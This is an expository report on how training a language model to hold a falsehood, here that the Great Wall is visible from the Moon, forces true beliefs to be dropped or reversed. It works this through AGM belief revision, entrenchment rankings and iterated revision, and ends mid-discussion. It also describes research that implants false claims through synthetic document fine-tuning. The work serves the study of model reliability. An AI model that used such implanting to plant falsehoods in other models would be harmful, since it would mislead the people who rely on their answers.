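# How consistency pressure spreads an entrenched falsehood through a model's beliefs

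## What it means to train a false belief into a model and keep it consistent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human-written text that contains many false claims, and they repeat some of them in their answers. Some kinds of training also push a model to keep its answers consistent. A model that firmly holds a false claim and must avoid contradicting itself has to give up some true beliefs that conflict with the claim.

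One popular falsehood is that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. A *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon made the claim in 1932, according to Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?*, and it persisted after the Moon landings. The wall is too thin to see from that distance. The average eye can separate two points about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. The wall is perhaps 10 metres across at its wider parts and the Moon is 380,000 kilometres away, so Scientific American's *No, You Can’t See the Great Wall of China from Space* calculates that the wall would look like a line one ten-thousandth of an arcminute thick. Long thin lines are easier to see than dots, but the thinnest line people can detect, a black one on a bright background, is still about two arcseconds wide, according to laboratory experiments cited in López-Gil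 (2008), *Is it Really Possible to See the Great Wall of China*. That is more than 300 times the wall's apparent width from the Moon.

Now suppose someone believes the claim anyway and refuses to contradict themselves. They have to change something in the arithmetic, and they have a few options:

- The average human eye is about 11,000 times sharper than measurements show. (López-Gil, who assumes a narrower wall, makes it 17,000 times.)
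- The wall is about 110 kilometres wide.
- The Moon is about 34 kilometres away, roughly three times the height at which airliners fly.
- The wall shines, like a mirror in the sun or a row of very powerful lamps.

Any one of these would be enough, but each commits the believer to more. If the eye is that sharp, the wall can't be the only visible structure. López-Gil points out that astronauts who could see it would also see the Pyramids, the Eiffel Tower and probably their own houses. Yet Neil Armstrong reported seeing continents, lakes and patches of white on blue, but no man-made structures. Alan Bean of Apollo 12 says in NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), "No man-made object is visible at this scale." So whichever option the believer picks, they must also hold that the astronauts were careless, unlucky or lying. The belief that the astronauts are reliable witnesses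 is an auxiliary belief, meaning one that links a claim to the evidence for or against it, and a believer can give it up to save the claim.

In the formal theory of belief revision, which of these beliefs should go depends on entrenchment, a ranking of how reluctant the person would be to give up each one. The ranking is needed because logic alone doesn't determine the choice.

### How a language model comes to have beliefs

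A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The result is a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the distribution of language in the training text. Pretraining favors truth only indirectly, because true statements are often the common ones.

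Developers then train the base model further, which is called post-training or fine-tuning. They may use example conversations, documents on a chosen subject, or the judgements of human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a thin layer on top. Facts are not stored separately in the model, so training on one claim can disturb others.

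Whether any of this amounts to belief is disputed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists the question among a dozen open problems. A model might resemble an agent with a single set of beliefs. It might instead simulate many speakers, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs a developer changes by training it. Or it might be closer to a database, which stores whatever its curators put in, whether or not the entries agree. Hase and colleagues also see no obvious reason why a little fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs should cause anything like belief revision.

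The experiments don't need to settle this as long as they have a working definition of "believe". In this report, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers, its reasoning and its internal representations. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model told to pretend that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will answer as if it believed this, but will stop when the instructions are removed. So what it means to report that a model believes something depends on what the experimenter measured.

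### Consistency, closure and truth

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. It is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Someone may believe that the Great Wall is 10 metres wide and that no eye can make out a 10-metre strip from the Moon, without concluding that the wall is invisible from there. Their beliefs are consistent but not closed. If they also believe the popular claim that the wall is visible from the Moon, their beliefs are inconsistent, whether or not they notice.

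No person believes everything their beliefs imply, because any belief has infinitely many consequences. It also isn't always clear which consequences are interesting. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the Moon were made of cheese. Would it mean that NASA brought back cheese from the Apollo missions and told the public it was rock? When a claim is that far from the truth, there is no obvious next-best account of the world.

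Consistency pressure is any training or reasoning step that penalises a model for holding contradictory claims or for rejecting what its claims imply. The pressure doesn't determine which of two conflicting claims the model drops. A model that holds both the Great Wall claim and the ordinary facts about eyesight can avoid the penalty by dropping either the claim or the facts.

Consistency does not imply truth, then. Consider these three sentences:

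1. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye.
2. The human eye can make out a strip 10 metres wide from 380,000 kilometres away.
3. The Apollo astronauts missed the wall only because clouds covered China whenever they looked.

They don't contradict each other. The second supports the first, and the third disposes of the evidence against it. All three are false.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found something similar in small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the experiment and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. Krestnikov measured the probability that the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution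 and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

Against random errors, the largest model in this comparison (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) scored 59.0%, a mild preference for the truth. Against the consistent false rule it showed no preference, scoring 48.8% overall and 49.3% where the right and wrong solutions were equally long. In a further test on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% as the random errors became predictable enough for the model to learn which one to expect. One false rule of a different design was an exception, with preference shifting toward the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. These models had no post-training, but I still expect that ordinary training can filter out some scattered mistakes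 and is much less able to filter out a consistent falsehood.

### How falsehoods get into training

The most direct way for a model to acquire a false belief is to copy it from what people write. TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022) is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you break a mirror. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) reports that the largest model in the original experiment answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while smaller ones correctly answered that the mirror shatters. The larger model was better at reproducing what people usually write.

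That result is old, and current models do much better. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions, and recent models come close to the human baseline on a revised version of the test. Their scores may be somewhat inflated. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that has no access to the question and uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. It distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time.

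Models are probably most likely to keep copying a human misconception when nobody has written a well-known debunking of it. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) tested 178 people in Spain and the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements about autism. The models did well on myths that the medical literature explicitly rejects, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives. The overall error rates, 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for people, are a less reliable comparison. The item-by-item figures for people average about 22% agreement with a myth and 28% failure to agree with a fact, and no average of those two numbers gives 36.2%.

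Raters are a second possible route. If a rater shares a misconception or prefers the answer that sounds familiar, RLHF will reward the falsehood. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison of chatbots and physicians in which evaluators preferred the chatbots' answers for quality and empathy, although nobody had separately checked the answers' accuracy. That is evidence that preference and accuracy need to be measured separately, but it doesn't show raters training a particular myth into a model. Overall, post-training seems to reduce common misconceptions.

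Official positions can enter a model through the text it learns from or through a developer's choice of fine-tuning data. The claim that the Great Wall is visible from space was close to an official position in China. Elementary school textbooks taught it for years, and the Ministry of Education moved to revise them only after Yang Liwei, the country's first astronaut, returned from orbit in 2003 and admitted that he hadn't seen the wall. The most recent evidence on current chatbots is fairly reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with researchers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to test chatbots on 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but these narratives were only months old, and most of the text about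 them may have been critical. A claim that a whole school system has taught for decades would be a harder test.

Some of what a model learned was true at the time but has since become false. Training text stops at some date, so the model misses later changes, a limitation that *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes in general terms. For example, a model whose training text ends before a singer releases a new album will name the previous album as the latest. Correcting outdated facts is the usual reason for knowledge editing, which means changing a chosen fact in a trained model, usually by altering its weights.

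Researchers implant false claims in a model so that they know exactly what it learned and when. One common method, synthetic document fine-tuning, is to fine-tune the model on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. But the documents need not endorse the claim. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that said Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics but repeatedly warned that this was false. The models then answered a broad range of questions as if he had won. Across a set of such invented claims, the average belief rate in one large model rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the documents had a different effect from reading them, since the models recognised the claim as false when the same documents appeared in the prompt instead.

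### Four possible outcomes

Suppose, then, that a developer trains a model to say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Four things could happen to the rest of what it believes:

- The model rejects the falsehood. After training it still answers that the wall is not visible, or it repeats the claim only in the exact wording it was trained on and denies it everywhere else.
- The falsehood stays isolated. The model affirms the claim, but it still gives the correct figures for eyesight and distance and, if a user asks for the calculation, concludes that a 10-metre strip would be invisible.
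- The falsehood spreads to the beliefs it bears on. The model now overstates the sharpness of the eye, or adds motorways to the list of things visible from the Moon, or doubts the astronauts.
- It also damages beliefs it has no bearing on. The model gets worse at chemistry, say, or becomes readier to accept unrelated myths.

Isolating the false claim leaves the model inconsistent but limits the loss of true beliefs. If the model keeps the claim, it can become consistent only by changing related beliefs to fit, so a method that succeeds at making models consistent could make this one wrong about more things. Logic doesn't require any damage to unrelated beliefs. That damage probably comes from the training itself, which changes weights that different beliefs share.

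In practice, spreading is hard to distinguish from damage, because someone has to decide which beliefs should affect which others. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate after all. This should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is unclear by how much. To get a definite answer, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate how probable each related belief should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the calculated ones. Outside this artificial setting, with real models and real falsehoods, there are no correct probabilities to compare against, so experimenters have to specify by hand which beliefs they think should change.

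## Which true beliefs must go: the Great Wall claim in the logic of belief revision

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors conditional sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Their theory describes how a believer should take in a new claim that conflicts with what they already hold. It applies whether or not the new claim is true, so the rules for accepting a discovery also cover accepting the falsehood that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. One can use them to work out what else the believer would have to get wrong.

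### Three ways to change a belief set

AGM represents a believer by a belief set, K, a deductively closed set of sentences. The letter g stands for "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon with the naked eye" and ¬g for its negation. Someone who knows the relevant facts about eyes, distances and walls has ¬g in their belief set, even if they have never thought about it.

Expansion, written K + g, adds g and everything that then follows to K, and removes nothing. This works well if g is consistent with K. But if ¬g is already in K, the result contains a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. The believer would accept that the Wall is visible, that it is invisible, and every unrelated claim as well.

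Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes a sentence p from a belief set K, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply p. Deleting only "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" is not enough, because that sentence still follows from the facts about eyesight and distance.

Revision, written K ∗ g, adds g and removes whatever has to go to keep the set consistent. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines it in terms of the other two operations:

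K ∗ g = (K ÷ ¬g) + g

The believer first stops believing that the Wall is invisible (¬g), then adds the claim that it is visible (g) and draws the consequences. Adding g once ¬g is gone creates no contradiction. As Huber (2014) points out in *Belief Revision I*, the hard choices therefore all come in the contraction, the step that removes ¬g.

### What the postulates require

AGM doesn't prescribe a single method of revision. It consists of eight postulates that any reasonable method should satisfy. Applied to the Wall, the six basic ones are:

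- Closure: the new belief set contains everything that follows from its members.
- Success: the new belief set contains g.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with g.
- Vacuity: if g is compatible with the old beliefs, the believer keeps all of them.
- Consistency: the new belief set is consistent, unless g contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: the wording of g makes no difference, so logically equivalent claims lead to the same result.

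The other two postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, deal with compound claims. Suppose someone revises by g and the result is compatible with a further claim h, say that the Wall has a tin roof. Together, they require that revising by "g and h" gives the same beliefs as revising by g and then simply adding h.

The Success postulate corresponds to the training. A developer who trains a model until it holds g has decided in advance that g stays, so the model can only adjust its other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates as an account of rational belief, because a sensible person may find some statements too implausible to accept on any evidence. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, note that AGM assumes the believer has good reason to trust the new information over the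 old, and that this is obviously the wrong policy in some situations.

Some versions of the theory drop the success postulate. In semi-revision, for example, the believer accepts g only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. That would describe a model that resists its training, but the rest of this section assumes that the training worked.

### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

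The postulates leave open which beliefs the believer gives up. Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988), in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment*, settled this with a ranking. A belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so a believer would normally give up a single fact before a law of nature. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q". The ranking has to meet five conditions:

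- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. Nobody can give up q and consistently keep p, so p can't be the harder one to lose.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ "p and q", or q ≤ "p and q". To give up "p and q" it is enough to give up one of them, so the conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker half.
- Minimality: if the belief set is consistent, the sentences at the very bottom are the ones that the believer doesn't believe.
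- Maximality: only logical truths are at the very top.

A belief set has infinitely many members, but a short list of basic beliefs can determine how they all rank. Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza, in *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, use a rule that Mary-Anne Williams devised for this purpose. Each basic belief gets a level, and any other belief gets the highest level j such that the basic beliefs at level j or above imply it, so a derived belief is as firm as the weakest premise in the best proof of it.

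Suppose someone has these five basic beliefs. The levels are chosen for illustration.

- Level 5, geometry: the apparent width of a distant object, in radians, is its real width divided by its distance.
- Level 4, distance: the Moon is 384,000 kilometres away.
- Level 3, eyesight: the naked eye cannot make out anything with an apparent width below one arcminute.
- Level 2, narrowness: the Great Wall is about 10 metres wide.
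- Level 1, trust: the astronauts were right to deny that the Wall is visible from the Moon.

An arcminute is about 1/3,438 of a radian. At 384,000 kilometres, the narrowest visible object is therefore about 112 kilometres across.

The eyesight belief is a simplification, since the eye can see long thin lines down to a width of about two arcseconds. At the Moon's distance, that is a line 3.7 kilometres wide. Using this more accurate figure would change the numbers below but not which beliefs must go.

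### Working through the revision

The believer now has to accept g. The first step is to find the level of ¬g, the belief they must give up. Geometry, distance, eyesight and narrowness together imply ¬g, and the lowest of them is at level 2. The other three don't imply ¬g without narrowness, because they don't specify how wide the Wall is. So ¬g is at level 2. Trust in the astronauts also implies ¬g, but only at level 1.

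Under Huber's rule for revision, the believer keeps every belief that is more entrenched than ¬g, adds g, and then adds everything that follows from these beliefs. The believer here keeps the beliefs about geometry, distance and eyesight, but gives up those about trust and the wall's narrowness.

A single belief b survives exactly if "g implies not-b" is less entrenched than "g implies b". Here "g implies b" means only that either g is false or b is true. The test follows from the rule, which puts b in the new belief set if "g implies b" is more entrenched than ¬g. Since only a false claim can imply both b and not-b, ¬g is equivalent to the conjunction of "g implies b" and "g implies not-b". It is therefore exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. If "g implies b" is more entrenched than ¬g, the less entrenched one must be "g implies not-b".

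For the five basic beliefs, the test gives:

| Belief b | Level of "g implies b" | Level of "g implies not-b" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 5 | 2 | Stays |
| Distance | 4 | 2 | Stays |
| Eyesight | 3 | 2 | Stays |
| Narrowness | 2 | 3 | Reversed |
| Trust | 2 | Top (logical truth) | Reversed |

In the last two rows the believer stops holding b and comes to believe the opposite. Geometry, distance and eyesight imply that a visible Wall is at least 112 kilometres wide. The believer has kept all three and accepted that the Wall is visible, so they conclude that it is that wide. They also conclude that the astronauts who denied it was visible were wrong.

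Suppose instead that narrowness is at level 3 and eyesight is at level 2, with everything else unchanged, including ¬g at level 2. The believer then still believes that the Wall is 10 metres wide but gives up the belief about the limit of eyesight, concluding that the human eye can make out a 10-metre strip from the Moon.

Both believers are consistent, and each has accepted the same falsehood and lost two true beliefs. But one now believes that the Great Wall is as wide as a small country, while the other believes that people have impossibly sharp eyes. I expect the second mistake to spread further, because many more beliefs depend on how well people can see than on how wide the Great Wall is. That is also a reason to rank general laws above single facts, since accepting a falsehood does less harm when few other beliefs depend on the one given up for it.

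The theory doesn't specify where the levels come from. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) list this among the obstacles to using AGM in practice, because it requires a ranking but gives limited guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. To predict what a particular language model will lose, someone would have to measure how firmly it holds the relevant beliefs before the training starts. Otherwise it is too easy to see which beliefs the model lost and conclude that those must have been the weak ones.

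### How firmly the new falsehoods are held

Let t be a true belief that the believer has kept, and let c be anything that follows from g and t together. By dominance, c is at least as entrenched as "g and t". By conjunctiveness, "g and t" is at least as entrenched as at least one of its two conjuncts. By transitivity, c is at least as entrenched as the less entrenched of g and t.

Possibilistic logic, which attaches a degree of certainty to each sentence, has the same rule. A conclusion drawn from two premises has the lower of their two degrees, unless another proof supports a higher one (Dubois and Prade, 2015, *Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic*).

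Suppose the training puts g at level 4 and leaves the surviving beliefs where they were. (AGM doesn't supply a new ranking after a revision, which is a problem for theories of repeated revision.) The belief that the Wall is at least 112 kilometres wide follows from g, geometry, distance and eyesight. The weakest of these is eyesight, at level 3, so the new belief is at level 3 or above. The true belief about the Wall's width was only at level 2, so the believer now holds the false width more firmly than they held the true one.

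The number of steps in the argument makes no difference either. A conclusion twenty steps from the falsehood is still as firm as the weakest premise used to reach it. Probability works differently, since a conclusion that needs many uncertain premises can be less likely than any one of them.

### Every proof has to lose a premise

The ranking determines which beliefs go in a particular case. It's also possible to say something about how many must go without knowing the ranking at all, using an idea that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1994. A kernel, in this case, is a set of basic beliefs that implies ¬g and would stop implying it if any one member were missing. It is a proof that the Wall is invisible, with no spare premises. The example has two kernels:

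- geometry, distance, eyesight and narrowness
- trust

If the believer kept every member of either kernel, ¬g would still follow and contradict g, so they have to give up at least one belief from each. A set that contains at least one member of every kernel is called a hitting set, and the believer loses the fewest beliefs by giving up a hitting set of the smallest possible size. Here, each such set consists of trust and one of the other four beliefs. Under the ranking, the believer gives up trust and narrowness.

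*Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann, 2000) shows that looking for faults in a circuit is almost the same problem. Engineers start by assuming that every component works, and then observe an output that this assumption rules out. In one example, a circuit has three logic gates, and the observed output is impossible if two particular gates both work. The minimal diagnoses are that the first of these two gates is broken or that the second is. The observation corresponds to g, and the assumptions that the components work correspond to the beliefs that can be given up. In a circuit, the observation is normally correct and the search finds a real fault, but someone who has accepted a false claim about the Great Wall carries out the same search and ends up rejecting a true belief.

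Kernels also explain why believing a thoroughly refuted claim can require giving up more beliefs than believing an obscure one. Suppose all twelve people who walked on the Moon had separately denied that the Wall is visible, and the believer's trust in each of them was a separate basic belief. Each of those beliefs would form a one-member kernel, and the believer would have to give up all twelve. But if all twelve proofs also relied on a shared premise, such as that NASA reports its astronauts' words honestly, the believer could dismiss every denial by giving up that premise alone. This may be part of the appeal of conspiracy theories, which let a believer dismiss a lot of evidence while giving up only a few basic beliefs.

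Following the ranking doesn't always minimise the number of beliefs given up. Suppose that, instead of the belief about the Wall's width, the believer has five beliefs at level 2, each saying that a particular survey was accurate, and every survey found a width of about 10 metres. The believer could restore consistency by giving up only two beliefs, eyesight and trust. But eyesight is at level 3, so under the ranking the believer keeps it and gives up trust and all five surveys, six beliefs in total. The ranking compares levels but doesn't add them up, so the believer will give up any number of weak beliefs to keep one that is slightly stronger.

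### How little the postulates protect

The AGM postulates allow a believer who accepts the Great Wall claim to lose beliefs that have nothing to do with the Wall. Full meet revision, for example, satisfies all eight postulates. Under this policy, a believer keeps all their old beliefs if the new claim is compatible with them, and otherwise discards everything except the new claim and what follows from it. A believer who used this policy to accept that the Wall is visible from the Moon, contrary to their old beliefs, would have no opinion about the boiling point of water or the capital of France.

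The postulates allow this because Vacuity and Inclusion, which might seem to prevent it, don't restrict the result when g contradicts the old beliefs. Vacuity applies only if g is compatible with the old beliefs. Inclusion limits the result to what follows from the old beliefs together with g, and everything follows from a contradiction.

It's less obvious why full meet revision would count as minimising loss, but the idea behind it is natural. It takes all the largest parts of the old belief set that don't imply ¬g and keeps only the sentences that appear in every one. But a belief set is closed under logical consequence, so one that contains ¬g also contains "If Paris is the capital of France, then the Wall is not visible from the Moon". This conditional and the belief that Paris is the capital of France together imply ¬g, so one of the largest parts keeps the conditional and drops the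 belief about Paris. The same argument applies to every belief that doesn't follow from g, so none of them appears in all the parts.

Freund and Lehmann object that the AGM postulates don't enforce the principle of keeping as many old beliefs as possible. Yet the postulate they propose adding requires that when a new claim contradicts the old beliefs, the result doesn't depend on what those beliefs were. Two people who agreed about nothing except that the Wall is invisible would agree about everything once they accepted that it is visible. Freund and Lehmann admit that their postulate conflicts to some degree with that principle, but they prove that it is compatible with AGM.

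An entrenchment ranking does better than full meet revision, but it can still remove beliefs that have nothing to do with the new claim. Suppose the believer also holds, at level 1, that a cousin's birthday is in March. The rule keeps only beliefs above level 2, so it removes this one. The belief fails the survival test because "g implies that the birthday is in March" and "g implies that it isn't" both follow from ¬g and so both get level 2, and a tie is not enough for survival. The believer ends up with no belief about the birthday, not a false one.

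Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, call this the drowning effect. Revision removes everything that isn't entrenched enough, including, as Dubois and Prade note, sentences that play no part in any minimal contradiction. AGM can avoid this. A ranking of all sentences could put "Even if the Wall is visible, the birthday is in March" at level 3, and the belief about the birthday would survive. The effect occurs because a short list of levels doesn't contain that information.

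Benferhat and colleagues propose two ways to avoid it. One is to work down the levels, keeping as many basic beliefs at each level as are consistent with those already kept. In the example, the believer accepts g and keeps geometry, distance and eyesight. Narrowness is inconsistent with these, so the believer drops it. At level 1, the believer drops trust but keeps the birthday.

Rohit Parikh's 1999 relevance condition deals with the problem more directly. If a belief set divides into parts that share no vocabulary, a revision should change only the parts that share vocabulary with the new claim. Every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind, and the condition is compatible with the AGM postulates. It rules out full meet revision and preserves the belief about the cousin's birthday.

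But Parikh's condition protects fewer beliefs than it seems to. Beliefs about astronauts connect the Great Wall to lunar geology, and beliefs about eyesight connect it to medicine and road signs. If someone has ordinary general knowledge, the part of their beliefs that contains the Wall is probably very large, and the condition doesn't limit changes inside that part.

### How to count the damage

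We can't compare two revisions by counting the false beliefs each one leaves if we count everything in the belief set. A believer who holds g and then learns a truth t also comes to hold "g and t", which is false because g is false. Every new truth therefore adds a falsehood, and a year of studying chemistry would raise the believer's count of false beliefs even if everything learned was true.

Restricting the count to a finite number of sentences doesn't help much. Suppose a believer has an answer to each of five independent yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible combinations of answers. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, there are 2³² different sentences about these questions, one for each set of combinations in which a sentence could be true. The believer accepts the half that are true in the combination they think is the real one.

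Now suppose the believer is wrong about one of the five questions. Exactly half of the sentences they accept are then false, which is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The number stays the same however many of the other four they also get wrong.

Counting basic propositions avoids this. In the five-question example, one believer has one false belief and the other has five. For the Great Wall, it helps to keep separate counts of the true basic beliefs lost and the false ones held afterwards:

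| Method of revision | True basic beliefs lost | False basic claims held |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment ranking | 2 (narrowness, trust) | 3 (g, the wide Wall, the mistaken astronauts) |
| Full meet revision | 5 (all of them) | 2 (g, the mistaken astronauts) |

Full meet revision discards more true beliefs than revision by ranking, but it leaves fewer false ones. The believer who used the ranking kept their beliefs about geometry, distance and eyesight, and reasoned correctly from them to a 112-kilometre wall. Full meet revision would therefore score better in an experiment that measured only new false beliefs, even though it discards more knowledge.

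Counts of basic propositions still depend on how someone draws up the list. One list might have a single belief about the Wall's width where another has five beliefs about surveys. The two can describe much the same knowledge, but the same falsehood removes two beliefs from the first list and six from the second. An experimenter should therefore fix the list before training the model. A count also leaves out how wrong each belief is, so believing that the Wall is 3.7 kilometres wide counts the same as believing that it is 112 kilometres wide. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* notes more generally that measures of the size of a change need not be as simple as counting the beliefs that someone adopts or abandons.

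### Believers who don't draw every conclusion

Because no one's beliefs are deductively closed, the theory seems to describe no actual believer, human or machine. Logicians who use the theory accept this. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024), for instance, calls closed sets a useful but idealised abstraction. Levi defended the theory by treating a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which may be far more than they actually believe. This is a reasonable account of what a believer ought to accept, but it is less helpful for predicting answers, because a model might be committed to a 112-kilometre-wide wall and still say 10 metres when a user asks.

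A better reply replaces the closed set with a belief base, which is a list, usually finite, of the beliefs that someone holds independently of any others. Their other beliefs are derived from these and are dropped when they lose their support. The five beliefs with levels were already a belief base. The conditional about Paris and the Great Wall isn't in it, so it can't count as separate evidence against g. Even the most drastic policy, giving up every member of every kernel, would keep the belief about Paris.

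Belief bases can also distinguish between people who believe the same things for different reasons. The following example is adapted from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about a vote in parliament. Anna and Ben believe that the Wall is narrow and that it is invisible from the Moon. Anna read the two claims separately. Ben read that the Wall is narrow, and that it is invisible from the Moon if and only if it is narrow. Their closed belief sets are the same. If both then learn that the Wall is wide, Anna still believes that it is invisible, while Ben concludes that it is visible. Similarly, two models could give identical answers before training and lose different beliefs afterwards.

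The choice between a belief set and a belief base also affects whether lost beliefs come back. AGM contraction satisfies the recovery postulate, which means that if a believer gives up a sentence and later adds it again, all the original beliefs return. Suppose someone stops believing that the Wall is invisible, and also gives up the belief that it is narrow. Their closed belief set still contains "If the Wall is invisible, it is narrow". When they learn again that it is invisible, they regain the belief that it is narrow, although nobody has told them anything about its width. This needn't happen with a belief base. The conditional was never in the base, so the belief that the Wall is narrow stays lost until someone teaches it to them again. Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the theory, and I think the belief base gives the more plausible answer here.

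A base can also be inconsistent without becoming useless. Many different bases are inconsistent, but the only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence. If a model affirms the Great Wall claim and also gives the correct figures for eyesight and distance, we can sensibly describe its beliefs as a base with an unresolved conflict, whereas describing them as a closed set would imply that it believes everything.

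Even with a finite list, finding every kernel is hard, because a believer has to find every minimal proof that the new claim is false. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Wassermann suggests searching only the relevant part of the base, starting from the terms in the new claim and following connections outwards until they end or time runs out. In a larger circuit with eleven components, this search picked out three to examine, one of them unnecessarily.

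A believer who stops searching early will miss some conflicts and keep both the falsehood and some of the facts that refute it. How far a falsehood spreads therefore depends on how much reasoning the believer does, as well as on what they believe and how firmly. It also depends on which beliefs are basic. In a logic textbook the author lists these, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

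## When the claim is never given up: how later evidence is explained away

A model that has accepted the Great Wall claim still encounters true information that conflicts with it, such as a survey that puts the Wall's width at 10 metres, a textbook on eyesight, or an interview with an astronaut. Normally, enough of this evidence would weaken the model's belief in the claim. But if the developer keeps training the model on the claim, that belief stays and some other belief has to change each time.

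### What AGM leaves open after the first revision

The AGM postulates determine the result of a second revision only if the new information is consistent with the beliefs held after the first. If it conflicts with them, the postulates allow almost any result.

The gap comes from how AGM represents a believer. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, point out that the notation K ∗ g makes the outcome depend only on the old belief set K and the new claim g. Yet two people can both believe p and q but hold them with different firmness, so when they learn that p and q can't both be true, one drops q and the other drops p. A revision may also change how firmly the remaining beliefs are held, so the believer can't just reuse the old ranking of firmness for the next revision.

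Most later theories revise the ranking along with the beliefs. A convenient way to do this is to order possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) from most to least plausible. A person believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. A belief is more entrenched the further down the order you have to go to find a world where it is false.

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions on how the order may change. In the version for possible worlds, which *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) sets out, they apply as follows when someone learns g:

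- Worlds where g is true keep their order relative to each other.
- Worlds where g is false keep their order relative to each other.
- If a world where g is true was more plausible than one where g is false, it remains so.
- If it was at least as plausible, it remains at least as plausible.

Learning g can therefore move the g-worlds up relative to the others but never down. The conditions don't fix how far up, but they do rule out some methods. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) notes that many AGM operators violate them when applied twice.

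*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes the two best-known methods that satisfy the conditions as the two extremes. Natural revision, also known as minimal revision, moves only the most plausible g-worlds to the top and keeps the other worlds in the same order. Lexicographic revision puts every g-world above every world where g is false.

Three worlds are enough to show the difference:

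- Truth: the Wall is invisible from the Moon and 10 metres wide, and eyes are ordinary.
- Wide Wall: the Wall is visible and 112 kilometres wide, and eyes are ordinary.
- Sharp Eyes: the Wall is visible and 10 metres wide, and eyes are impossibly sharp.

The believer starts with the worlds in that order. Training then alternates between the claim and true evidence, first a survey showing that the Wall is 10 metres wide and later a test showing that eyes are ordinary. Each cell gives the order afterwards, starting with the world the believer accepts.

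| Input | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Wide Wall, Truth, Sharp Eyes | Wide Wall, Sharp Eyes, Truth |
| Survey | Truth, Wide Wall, Sharp Eyes | Sharp Eyes, Truth, Wide Wall |
| Training | Wide Wall, Truth, Sharp Eyes | Sharp Eyes, Wide Wall, Truth |
| Eye test | Wide Wall, Truth, Sharp Eyes | Wide Wall, Truth, Sharp Eyes |
| Training | Wide Wall, Truth, Sharp Eyes | Wide Wall, Sharp Eyes, Truth |

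After the survey, natural revision drops the claim and returns to the truth. This is mostly luck, because natural revision easily discards recent information and would have dropped a true claim just as fast.

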